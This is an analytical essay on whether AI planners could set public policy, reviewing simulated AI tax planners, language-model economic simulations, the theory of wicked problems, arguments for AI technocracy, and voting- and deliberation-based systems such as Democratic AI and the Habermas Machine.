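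The comparison was reasonably fair to the Saez formula, which needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. Zheng and colleagues used the value that gave the formula its best results, about 3, instead of the ordinary statistical estimate of 0.87. The formula did worse than the planner because it treats workers as independent of one another. When the planner raised taxes on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest gatherers lost income even though the higher rate did not apply to them. Real taxes surely have such effects too. The result is good evidence that a learning planner can account for interactions that a formula leaves out, but it doesn't show how large those interactions are in an actual country.

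The workers also learned to avoid tax. They could not hide income, but they could choose when to earn it. Suppose a government takes 50% of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% of anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. High earners in the simulation discovered tricks like this by trial and error. They did not bunch their income under a version of the progressive United States schedule, because it would have raised their bills. The AI planner lost revenue to this behaviour but still collected the most overall. Since simulated workers found this loophole, a government should expect accountants to find many more, including some that no simulation allows.

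Zheng and colleagues describe the AI's taxes as neither progressive nor regressive. On average, the highest rates fell on incomes from 39 to 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just below and just above. *Deep mechanism design*, a review article by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), instead reports rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on low incomes. The two accounts don't match, although the computer scientist David Parkes is an author of both. The taxes varied from one simulated world to another, which may explain some of the difference.

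On either account, few legislatures would pass such a schedule. Zheng and colleagues say that their environments are too complex for anyone to explain the rates intuitively, so a finance minister could defend the rates only by pointing to the simulation. The simulated workers also could not vote the planner out, emigrate or hide their earnings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the planner's lead depends on the welfare function its designers chose and on workers having no responses beyond those in the model.

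The researchers were clear that their results were not ready for use as real policy. A later version of the system dealt with Covid-19 lockdowns, and Tacchetti and colleagues report that it found a policy that it predicted would minimise deaths without undue job losses. They add that the results of any such exercise are only as good as the model behind it, and they discuss training planners on the choices and votes of real people as one possible remedy.

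### Planners built on language models

The world of wood and stone held at most ten workers, but *EconGym* (2025), a test platform for economic simulations, lists later simulations with 10,000 or more. Many researchers also replaced the workers who learned from scratch with language models, which can play a 32-year-old entrepreneur or a teacher from a written description. They often used a language model as the planner too.

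*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers whose skills and occupations followed US census data. A planner running on a small language model proposed changes to the tax brackets, waited for the workers to adjust, observed the resulting welfare and tried again. *LLM Economist* claims in its abstract that this improved on Saez's solutions, but its results section shows the Saez schedule ahead in both settings tested. In the more realistic setting, the planner raised welfare by 93% over actual US tax rates, while a Saez-style search raised it by 114%.

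Even the 93% figure is weak evidence about the American tax system. In that setting, a worker's utility dropped sharply if the language model's output for that worker expressed dissatisfaction with the taxes. The entrepreneur, for example, approved of a schedule that let him keep 68% of the next dollar he earned because his written description led him to want at least 65%. The planner was therefore rewarded partly for satisfying preferences that came from a prompt.

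Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In a society of 100, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good planner won and drifted when a bad one did. The planners in both societies were competent optimisers, but outcomes depended heavily on who controlled them.

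A rival system did better against the Saez formula in a different simulation. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a language model set taxes for 50 simulated households over ten years. It scored higher on equality times productivity than the Saez formula, US federal taxes and an economy with no taxes, although the Saez formula kept inflation lower. The untaxed economy had the lowest productivity of the four, whereas in the world of wood and stone it always had the highest. Wang and colleagues measure productivity by average wealth and Zheng and colleagues by total income, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, the two simulations give opposite results on whether taxes make a country less productive, and a minister would need evidence from outside both to choose between them.

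Language models also have values of their own that affect how they allocate work. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. They scored each of the 20 by multiplying the return on the work by the equality of its distribution. Most favoured output and gave most of the tasks to a few strong recipients. The models distributed tasks more evenly when their instructions included threats or temptations, and less evenly when the length of their answers was limited.

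None of the 20 models scored as well as a one-line rule that gave each task to whichever recipient had received the fewest so far. The rule scored 36.5 and the best model 30.1. Choosing at random scored 27.6, which beat 15 of the models. The test is a year old and its recipients were not people, so it is a poor guide to how current models would treat the unemployed. But the models that people rated most highly in conversation were often among the worst at this task, so a good general reputation is no reason for a government to put a model in charge of a budget.

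All this work assumes that simulated citizens behave like people, and Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested that directly in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* They put 100 language-model agents in a copy of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with no planner, and tracked every rupee. When they gave 20 of the agents 5,000 rupees each, the agents spent 3% to 4% of the money in the following 13 simulated days. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Thirteen days is a short time to spend it in, but other results were strange too. Between the quietest and the busiest conditions, tourist arrivals rose twelvefold and business revenue more than fourfold, yet wages hardly moved and owners changed the price of only about 0.3% of the items on their menus.

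An AI planner that tested a stimulus payment in this town would conclude that stimulus payments don't work. Its conclusion might change if the underlying language model were replaced, because Regmi and colleagues found that doing so changed every outcome they measured. Removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious recent attempt to tie a planner to a real economy. The researchers trained simulated households on records of how American families spent and worked, and adjusted the rest of the model to fit national statistics. A language model then proposed tax policies, tested them in the simulator and chose among them. The researchers compared its choices with those of the same language model without the simulator.

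When told to raise gross domestic product (GDP), the planner generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes. By the end of the run, people worked 13% more hours than under the unaided planner's taxes, and GDP was 9% higher. When told to raise welfare, it chose higher and more progressive taxes. Welfare rose by 34%, and GDP fell by 11%. The planner, the households and the world model were the same each time. Changing one line of the planner's instructions reversed the tax policy of a simulated United States, so whoever writes that line would hold much of the power that a finance ministry holds now.

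The forecasts behind these choices were accurate in some respects. Given the state of the economy in 2023, the model predicted output, consumption and productive capital in 2024 to within 0.8%. It did not predict the slump of 2020, but no model without information about the pandemic would have. When Mi and colleagues added that year's drop in working hours to the model, it produced a fall and a rebound much like the real ones.

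Tax policy, however, depends on how people change their behaviour when taxes change, which the model predicts poorly. Its errors in predicting how much a given household would change its working hours were 94% as large as the normal variation in those changes, so assuming the average change for every household would have been almost as accurate. In the model, only 7% of people did not work, against 24% in the survey. The gain in GDP came largely from longer working hours, so it depends on the part of the model that fits the data worst. The researchers also seem to have measured the gains in the same simulator that the planner used to choose its taxes. If so, any error that made a policy look better than it was would also have inflated its measured gains.

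Mi and colleagues encountered this limit when they compared their model with an older one by the economist Mark Gertler. They used both to simulate what would have happened if the American government had borrowed heavily in the years after 2014. In both models, people consumed more and businesses invested less, but output rose by 0.1% in the new model and fell by 0.5% in Gertler's. The borrowing never took place, so no data could show which model is right, and an AI planner deciding whether to borrow would rely on whichever model its designers had installed.

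## The case that social problems cannot be given an objective

In the economic simulations, researchers wrote the objective before running the planner. Rittel and Webber argued that nobody can do the same for a real social problem, because by the time people can state an objective, they have already made most of the decision.

### Stating the problem means choosing the remedy

Rittel and Webber used poverty as their example. A planner might begin by noting that poor people have low incomes, and then ask why. If the cause is a weak regional economy, the remedy is to attract employers. If it is a lack of skills, the planner has to ask which part of the education system fails people. Each answer narrows both the problem and its possible remedies. Once the planner can state the problem precisely enough to work on, for example that local schools teach too few people a trade, the statement already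 implies the remedy. Rittel and Webber concluded that formulating a wicked problem and conceiving its solution are the same process.

If this argument is right, the important decisions are made before optimisation begins, because whoever supplies the objective must first decide what is wrong and for whom. Several explanations of a social problem usually fit the facts, and people favour one partly because of their values. A city that tells an AI to maximise the number of people who complete drug treatment has already chosen treatment over housing, and the AI can only choose between clinics.

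*Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* (Hatipoğlu, 2026) applies the point to software that governments already use: "To optimise, one must first decide what counts as success." An agency that looks for benefit fraud has to protect public money without scaring off people who are entitled to help or treating every claimant as a suspect. Data can inform the choice between these aims, but Hatipoğlu argues that no dataset can rank them. An agency that adopts such software therefore adopts somebody's ranking. Claimants receive the result as a score or a flag, which is harder to dispute than an openly political decision.

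An economist who favours social welfare functions could reply that the city has given the AI the wrong instruction and should tell it to raise welfare. The AI could then treat the rival accounts of homelessness as hypotheses about causes, and nobody would have to decide beforehand what the problem really was. Suppose the AI puts the chance that rents are the main cause at 60% and the chance that addiction is at 40%. Building flats would add 10 units of welfare in the first case and 2 in the second, while treatment would add 3 and 9. The expected gain is then 6.8 from building and 5.4 from treatment, so the AI builds. It would switch to treatment if the chance that rents are the main cause fell below 50%.

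This is a good answer to half of Rittel and Webber's argument. With a broad enough objective, a planner can compare remedies that belong to different statements of the problem, and treat a dispute about causes as a dispute about probabilities. But somebody had to supply the 10, 2, 3 and 9, and an official who thinks sobriety is good in itself will score treatment higher than one who counts only how people feel. Defining welfare therefore involves the same hidden choice that stating the problem did.

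### What a more capable AI could learn

Most of the ten properties are easy to classify as problems of knowledge, values or responsibility, though Levine does not classify each one. Four are mainly problems of knowledge: planners lack a complete list of options, face a unique case each time, cannot cleanly separate a problem from its causes, and have few chances to experiment.

A far more capable AI should help with much of this. A planner who compares San Diego with five other cities may well miss the one difference that matters. A system that had studied thousands of cities would have a better chance of finding it, provided somebody had recorded it. The lack of a complete list of options matters less than it seems, because an optimiser that has not considered every possible measure can still find one that beats the current policy, even if it misses the best one.

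In *Position*, the computer scientist María Pérez-Ortiz gives a more technical list of twelve properties of wicked systems that break the assumptions of standard AI methods. She traces seven mainly to poor knowledge, two mainly to disagreement about aims, and three to both. One of the seven is that an AI system distorts the data it later learns from. If a system sends rangers to places where poachers have been, the poachers may move elsewhere or become more violent, so the next year's records reflect the patrols as well as the poaching.

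Pérez-Ortiz rates problems by how well people understand the causes and how far they agree on the aims. Her examples cover all four combinations:

| | People agree on the aims | People disagree on the aims |
|---|---|---|
| Causes well understood | Turning the turbines of a wind farm to produce the most electricity | Monitoring wildlife where people live off the land |
| Causes poorly understood | Predicting how a coral reef will respond to restoration | Using AI to manage water, fertiliser and pests on farms |

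She also makes the testable prediction that, in wicked settings, AI systems that pursue efficiency or another narrow objective will destabilise the wider system more often than they stabilise it. One of her examples is self-driving cars. They cut a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, but they also make travel easier, so people travel more. Over the full life cycle, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than electric cars with drivers. This is evidence against narrow objectives, and it slightly favours broad ones, since researchers could estimate the wider effect once they looked for it.

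For many of the twelve properties, Pérez-Ortiz names a branch of AI research that already addresses part of the difficulty, such as methods for data that change over time or for several competing objectives. Better AI could plausibly move a problem from the bottom row of the table to the top, but better forecasting alone would not move it from the right-hand column to the left.

Andersson and Törnberg (2018), in *Wickedness and the anatomy of complexity*, explain wickedness by the kind of system in which it arises. An engine is complicated because it has many specialised parts, but none has aims of its own, so an engineer can judge each part by what it does for the whole. A shoal of fish is complex because its members act independently, but they are alike enough for a computer to simulate them from a few rules. A society is both complicated and complex, because its firms, families and agencies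 are as specialised as engine parts and as independent as fish. They also keep inventing new things to do, and each invention changes what the others can do, so the rules governing their interactions change about as fast as the interactions themselves. People in such a system can foresee only a little way ahead, but the consequences of their actions have no clear limit.

Rainer Rehak goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, arguing that a calculation from social data is a true prediction only if the future turns out exactly like the past. This condition is too strict. Mi and colleagues' model closely predicted American output in 2024, although 2024 did not repeat 2023. It missed the slump of 2020, when a pandemic changed how the economy worked. A forecaster needs the economy to keep working the same way only for the period of the forecast, and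 a more capable AI could probably forecast further ahead. But it would also have to foresee what the firms and citizens it governed would invent with capable AI of their own.

Rittel and Webber's pessimism about experiments has held up less well. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* sets out criticisms by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos, who point to the work of Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee. Duflo and Banerjee won the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. A city could test rent subsidies in a similar way by holding a lottery among 1,000 eligible households, subsidising 500 of them, and comparing the two groups after two years. If the subsidy failed, the city could drop it.

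Pilots have limits too. Subsidies for 500 households will hardly affect rents in a large city, but subsidies for everyone might push them up, and the pilot would not show this. Researchers cannot test a motorway on a random sample of residents. In the subsidy pilot, they also have to choose what to compare after two years, such as stable tenancies, sobriety, earnings or the cost to taxpayers, and people who disagree about the aims of the subsidy will disagree about which to use.

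### What better forecasts would leave open

Disagreements about values can persist despite many scientific discoveries. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines disputes over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing. Scientific knowledge is central to all three, but the article concludes that more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve such problems.

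Whether an AI could do better depends on what values are, and Levine considers three views. On the first, values are whatever people want. An AI could learn these wants in detail, but it would still need a rule for weighing them against each other and a policy on the cruel ones. On the second, moral questions have right answers, and a machine might calculate them with less bias than a person. Levine doubts this because nobody has settled which method of calculation is correct. He also thinks good moral judgement considers a school or a market as a whole rather than variable by variable. On the third, all moral opinions are arbitrary, so it makes no difference who decides. Levine rejects this because what governments do plainly matters. Greater intelligence would settle the dispute only if the second view were right, and even then people would need a way to recognise an AI's answer as right.

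Andersson and Törnberg add that nobody can find the objective by studying the society, because a society serves no outside purpose. An engine is good if it drives the car, but a society is good or bad for the people and organisations within it, many of which are competing. This argument rules out deriving an objective from the society's purpose, but a social welfare function does not assume that the society has one. The problem is that economists can build many such functions. Andersson and Törnberg themselves suggest that a good society might be sustainable and strike a balance that most of its members find acceptable, which is already a rough objective.

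Elected governments rank some aims above others every time they pass a budget, so disagreement about aims does not make objectives impossible. The argument from values shows that an AI's objective is a political choice, but not that nobody can make it. Hatipoğlu's own conclusion is moderate. He accepts that algorithms can help officials see patterns, and asks that automation be more limited and easier to review the more a decision depends on competing values.

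The last of the ten properties, that planners have no right to be wrong, has little to do with whether an objective exists. Engineers have no right to be wrong about a bridge either, even though designing one is a very tame problem. A more capable AI would make fewer mistakes, but somebody would still have to take responsibility for the rest. When Levine asked ChatGPT and Claude whether AI could resolve wicked problems, both implied that it lacks the standing to do so. This is weak evidence about AI because, as Levine observes, the companies that make chatbots decide whether the chatbots refuse such questions. He worries that people will come to accept AI's answers because they are fast and cheap, and because people's own answers are not clearly better.

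### An architect, a battleship and a city

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, came close to the opposite view in the same year as Rittel and Webber, without citing them. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he argued that no firm boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. A problem is usually considered well structured if it has a definite test for solutions and a full description of the possible moves and their results, and if the solver can use these with a practicable amount of computation. Simon thought hardly any real problem met this standard.

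Even chess is not fully tame, although Rittel and Webber used it as a model of a tame problem. The rules define a best move in principle, but players cannot calculate it, so they rely on rough estimates of how good a position is. They cannot take a move back, and the opponent's reply may surprise them. Over a whole game, they have to keep redefining the problem. Simon called chess well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

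Simon thought the same about designing a house. The architect starts with a few needs and a budget from the client, and at this stage there is no definite test of a good design. As the work goes on, each decision brings further requirements to mind. For example, the heating must keep the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, and working out how to do that is a routine calculation. The architect deals with an ill-structured problem by working through a series of well-structured ones.

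Large organisations work in a similar way. Simon quoted an old account of how the British Admiralty designed battleships. The Sea Lords described the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted, and some fourteen departments worked out the details. Where their requirements clashed, officials met to find the compromises that would harm the ship least. Simon concluded that an AI could alternate between solving a small problem and retrieving knowledge that changes the problem, without any fundamentally new kind of method.

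In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reviewed four decades of later research and largely agreed with Simon, but added that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured. Everyday experience with AI also supports Simon, although language models work differently from the programs he had in mind. People give these models loosely worded requests for essays, software and travel plans, often without any agreed test of success, and get useful results.

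Under Simon's approach, San Diego would start with a rough aim, divide the work into shelter, rents, clinics and jobs, and revise the aim as results came in. The city would have an objective at every stage, even though nobody could have written the final one at the start. This weakens the claim that stating a problem and choosing its solution are a single act, because people can do a little of each in turn.

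Simon himself saw dangers in working this way. A later step can undo an earlier one without anyone noticing, and the order of the steps affects the result. An architect who begins with the façade will design a different house from one who begins with the floor plan. A city that opens clinics first may later find itself deciding how to fill them. Churchman had warned in 1967 that experts who tame one part of a wicked problem can mislead people into believing they have dealt with the whole.

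Simon's examples also have somebody in charge. The client can reject the house, and the Board of Admiralty approves the ship. The officials who looked for the least harmful compromise presumably agreed, more or less, on what a battleship is for. Residents who variously want sobriety, shelter and lower taxes have no such agreement, but their city council can still adopt a plan that many of them dislike. Simon's method can therefore work on social problems if people accept some procedure for ending the argument, but a better problem-solver cannot make them accept one.

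### Whether "wicked" describes a kind of problem

Arrhenius and Roussos think the concept of a wicked problem is itself confused. They regard the ten properties as a jumble of truisms, features of decisions in general, and outdated claims about social science. Every social problem is wicked if the properties are read broadly, but almost none is if they are read strictly. Natural scientists have messy problems too. Climate researchers must decide how to model equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and their decisions affect results of great moral and political importance. Arrhenius and Roussos conclude that "wicked" is only a dramatic label.

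Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having all the properties of a wicked problem. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, argue that wickedness comes in degrees and that governments should aim for progress, because demanding final solutions sets an impossible standard. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, describe how officials make such progress by closing some sub-questions and opening others until they reach a partial answer that they can act on.

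These are good reasons not to treat wicked problems as a separate class that no method can help with. They weaken the argument about objectives less, because it never depended on all ten properties. If people disagree about which outcome would be good, and no test can settle the disagreement, a planner cannot discover the objective by studying the problem. The climate example extends the argument, because morally important choices arise there within a technical calculation.

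Many opponents of optimisation recommend wide public participation and closer coordination across government. Daviter (2017), in *Coping, taming or solving*, observes that these reforms have no stopping rule either. Their supporters say that nobody can solve wicked problems, yet in effect ask officials to try. Daviter cites a study of Swedish wildlife management, which found that the quality of deliberation fell after the government moved decisions to lower levels and gave interested groups a larger role. Anyone judging an AI planner should compare it with results like these rather than with an ideal public debate.

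### An objective that expires

These criticisms leave two of the ten properties almost unchanged. Solutions to social problems are still good or bad rather than true or false, and there is still no ultimate test of a solution, partly because people disagree about how to assess the consequences. The lack of a stopping rule holds in a weaker form, since social problems have no built-in end point but a city can impose a deadline or budget. The claim that every attempt counts is still true of motorways, but much less true of a trial of rent subsidies.

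A society can still adopt an objective. A council could vote to give a year in stable housing twice the weight of a year of sobriety, and an AI could work out the best use of the budget. The result would be no more arbitrary than the budget the council would have passed without the AI. But the surviving properties do rule out a final objective, one that people would fix once and leave an AI to pursue indefinitely. Andersson and Törnberg advise treating all goals as tentative. Pérez-Ortiz wants the people who deploy an AI system in such settings to specify in advance what would make them modify or withdraw it.

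Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model does not allow for this, because its citizens' preferences and its formula are fixed. Making the objective provisional would also change which policies a planner should choose. Suppose a council reviews its weights every four years, and a new road would commit the land for fifty years. The road scores 100 by today's weights, while a scheme the city could adapt later scores 90. A planner that treats the weights as permanent will build the road, but one that expects them to change might choose the adaptable scheme.

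Suppose there is a 30% chance that a later council will adopt weights that give the road a score of only 40 and the adaptable scheme 80. The road's expected score then falls to 82, below the adaptable scheme's 87. The planner should now choose the adaptable scheme, but only if it can forecast what future councils will value, which is harder to check than a forecast of rents. The calculation also combines scores from two sets of weights, and the two councils have never agreed on how to compare them.

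## The proposal that people choose the aims and AI finds the means

A council that revises its objective every few years could still let an AI choose policies in between. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, defends this division of labour, an AI technocracy with democratically chosen aims.

### The magical decision box

The defence has three premises. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are. A society should adopt whichever policies best serve those values. AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including complex social and economic questions. It follows that a society should hand policymaking in those areas to AI.

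Sætra treats the third premise as a supposition. He did not believe that the AI of 2020 could run a government, and wrote that readers might consider his paper "null and void" until some AI could. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the AI tax planners of recent years have been shown to work only in simulators.

He keeps engineering out of the argument by imagining a society that finds a magical decision box of unknown origin. People give the box goals, constraints and information, and it returns decisions. In rigorous tests, its policies serve the goals much better than human experts' policies do, and nobody has found a major error. Nobody can work out how it reaches its decisions, even afterwards. He thinks people could come to trust such a box because of its record. Politicians already rely on experts whose calculations they can't follow, and care more about what a new tax system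 will achieve than about how the economists arrived at it.

The thought experiment assumes that people have already agreed on a test for the box to pass, and reaching that agreement is much of the difficulty. Traffic lights, one of the paper's examples, raise the same trade-off as speed limits. An AI that controlled them would need a figure for how many hours of delay the society will accept to prevent one death. Sætra acknowledged this gap, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether AI can optimise wicked political problems.

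Real AI systems, unlike the box, come from companies that mostly want to make a profit, so he adds two conditions. People must be able to supervise the system, step in when it fails and scale it back. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, many machine learning models trained on normal behaviour had problems. People must also keep control of their society's core values and direction. A parliament with a narrower remit could do this, or citizens could help to design the algorithms, as they did in WeBuildAI, a project that matched food donations with recipients. He expects debates about basic values to be easier to join than today's politics, and this is part of his reply to the charge that an AI government would lack legitimacy.

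### A redistribution rule that won votes

People who choose the aims need a way to give them to the AI. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used votes for this. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In their online game, four players received coins in each of ten rounds and decided how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a referee then divided it among them. One player always received 10 coins a round. The other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins.

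Political philosophy suggests several ways to divide such a fund. Suppose that the richest player pays in 5 of 10 coins, and that the others, who have 2 each, pay in everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6:

| Rule | Basis for the shares | Richest player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
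| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule favours the poorer players most, but it leaves the richest player with 7.5 coins, including the 5 that player kept back. If that player had contributed nothing, they would have kept all 10, and the others would have received only 3.2 each. In the experiments, the richest players did contribute less under this rule when the others were much poorer.

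Koster and colleagues first collected records of thousands of games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. A learning system then tested redistribution rules on these virtual players and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes. Finally, new players played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which rule to play under again for money. The three main experiments involved 4,776 people.

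The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, where three players had 2 coins each, it won 47% against the liberal egalitarian rule, a statistical tie. The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 62% of a new group of players preferred the AI.

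The winning rule paid people largely by the fraction of their coins they contributed, and gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It redistributed to the poor and was severe towards free riders, and none of the three standard rules does both.

The experiment by Koster's team was a half-hour game among people from British and American crowdsourcing sites, who never had to argue for their votes. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) complained that AI researchers were calling work on voting "democratic" with little regard for what the word means in politics. Koster's team claimed less than their title suggests, writing that their results do not support "AI government" and that elected people should decide what to implement.

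A follow-up experiment, reported by Tacchetti and colleagues, relied less on the researchers' judgement. The system began with a random rule, collected votes from real players, retrained and repeated the cycle. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed. The researchers also warn that players who know their behaviour will train the system might try to influence its final rule.

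### What a vote leaves out

Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist maximised a formula written by its designers, such as equality times productivity. In Democratic AI, nobody had to say how much weight to give equality, because the system found a balance that players liked. Its designers still shaped the result by deciding who would vote and how to count the votes.

A vote shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose a policy gives three people one unit of welfare each and takes ten from a fourth. The policy would pass by three votes to one, but a planner that maximises average welfare would reject it because total welfare falls by seven units.

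Training on votes can make this worse. In the voting model of Koster and colleagues, the chance that a player votes for a rule depends on the player's payouts relative to their starting coins. Someone who would get three units less than under the rival rule has about a 1.5% chance of voting for it. Doubling that person's loss therefore lowers the system's expected vote count by at most 0.015, while giving an undecided player an extra half unit raises it by 0.17. Training thus gives the system almost no incentive to limit the losses of players who are already very unlikely to vote for it.

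The researchers saw something like this happen when they trained a second system on virtual players who maximised their own returns. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, the system learned to pay the three poorer players and neglect the richest. This approach failed with real people because the richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. Given the choice, 57% of players voted for the original AI's rule.

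Koster and colleagues conclude that people do not want a rule that serves only the majority. But the richest player was safe mainly because the others needed that player's coins. Homeowners who form the majority in a city do not depend on its homeless people in this way. The researchers accept that their method could let a majority exploit a minority, and suggest building protections into the objective, much as constitutions protect minorities. Somebody would then have to decide how much weight to give those protections, so part of the objective would again be a formula that the voters had not chosen.

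### Group statements drafted by a machine

People who vote for one of two rules do not give their reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) asked for reasons as well in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions in a simulated election to pick the best. The members ranked the leading drafts, criticised the winner and then ranked revised statements. Each question took about 15 minutes.

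The 5,734 participants were all from the United Kingdom, and most came from a crowdsourcing site. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a rival mediator and earned a bonus for each statement that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the human and machine statements summarised the group's opinions. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how professionals would do. The language model was already dated in 2024, so a current one might do better.

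Groups became less divided after using the machine. In one set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. But people also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator outperformed the machine, so the procedure may explain more of the convergence than the AI does.

The system treated minorities better than a plain majority vote would. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and by the researchers' measure its opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Minorities were less successful than majorities at changing minds, as the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

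Tessler and colleagues then repeated the experiment as an online citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. If an AI planner had taken its aims from this assembly, the majority would have given it opposite aims on asylum before and after a single session.

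Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that participants act only four times per question, always alone, and that they don't control the agenda. An AI drafted the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. The participants' lack of control over the agenda matters for Sætra's second condition, because people who only answer other people's questions do not control their society's direction. As Palomo Hernández grants, letting participants choose the topics would easily fix this. His objection that the machine cannot finish without an agreement is less convincing, since a group statement can report that the group's members disagree.

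*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related complaint from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted people to steer debate towards consensus. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sætra warns that the system could become a "consensus machine" and notes that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. His concern has moved towards protecting democracy from AI. *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, from the podcast Pondering AI, introduces him as the author of a recent book, *How to Save Democracy from AI*.

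The team's later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), raises the more practical problem that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would amount to miscounting their votes in a simulated election.

### When the means change the aim

On Sætra's plan, people settle their values before the AI looks for policies. Suppose San Diego's council tells an AI to make sure nobody sleeps outdoors. The AI reports that it can house 1,800 of 2,000 people for $40 million a year. The other 200 have refused every ordinary offer, and housing them would take another $40 million or the power to force them indoors. Some councillors decide that 90% is enough. Others realise they never wanted anyone forced indoors, although they had not thought to say so.

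An economist could reply that the target was only a crude summary of the councillors' values. In principle this is right, because a complete social welfare function would have specified where the AI should stop, and would therefore separate aims from means. But the council would have to decide how to weigh every trade-off that any policy might raise, including those nobody has thought of, and people mostly discover how they weigh such trade-offs when they face a real choice.

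British probation reform shows how one aim can turn out to be two. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the probation service and gave 21 private companies payment-by-results contracts to reduce reoffending. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) recounts that the share of offenders who reoffended then fell slightly, while the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. The aim had seemed clear until these two measures moved in opposite directions. The ministry then needed to know whether it cared more about the number of reoffenders or the number of crimes.

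The allocation of donated kidneys in the United States is a better case, because there people did revise the aim. In the early 2000s the system prioritised patients by their time on the waiting list and the extra years of life they could expect. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes subsequent objections that the rule was unfair to older people, took too little account of medical urgency and might disadvantage some demographic groups. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten variables, which both doctors and patient groups praised. People had found out what they wanted from the system partly by living with the old one.

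### What repeated rounds ask of citizens

Defenders of the division of labour can accept all this and let people revise the aims in rounds. The AI proposes a plan and explains what people would have to give up, people adjust their aims, and the AI plans again. Herbert Simon's architect and client work similarly. The Habermas Machine and the follow-up to Democratic AI both show that a machine can take part in such a process. This is the defenders' best reply. It gives up the idea that people settle their aims before the AI starts planning, but people still choose the aims.

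The method takes a lot of time. The Habermas Machine took 15 minutes per question, without any expert evidence. At that rate, a citizen who helped to settle 200 questions a year would spend 50 hours on them. A random sample of citizens could do the work for everyone else, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* notes that citizens' assemblies already take up several weekends for a few dozen people, and that most people are never invited. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

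Larger groups also make the results harder to check. A resident cannot easily tell whether an AI's summary of 1,000 opinions has left some out or made some up. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The Habermas Machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could at least check the statement from their own table. But if one person at every table held the same unusual view, it might vanish from all 100 statements even though 100 people shared it. The machine's designers have tested it only on groups of up to five, so nobody knows whether it would still give weight to minority views after three rounds of merging.

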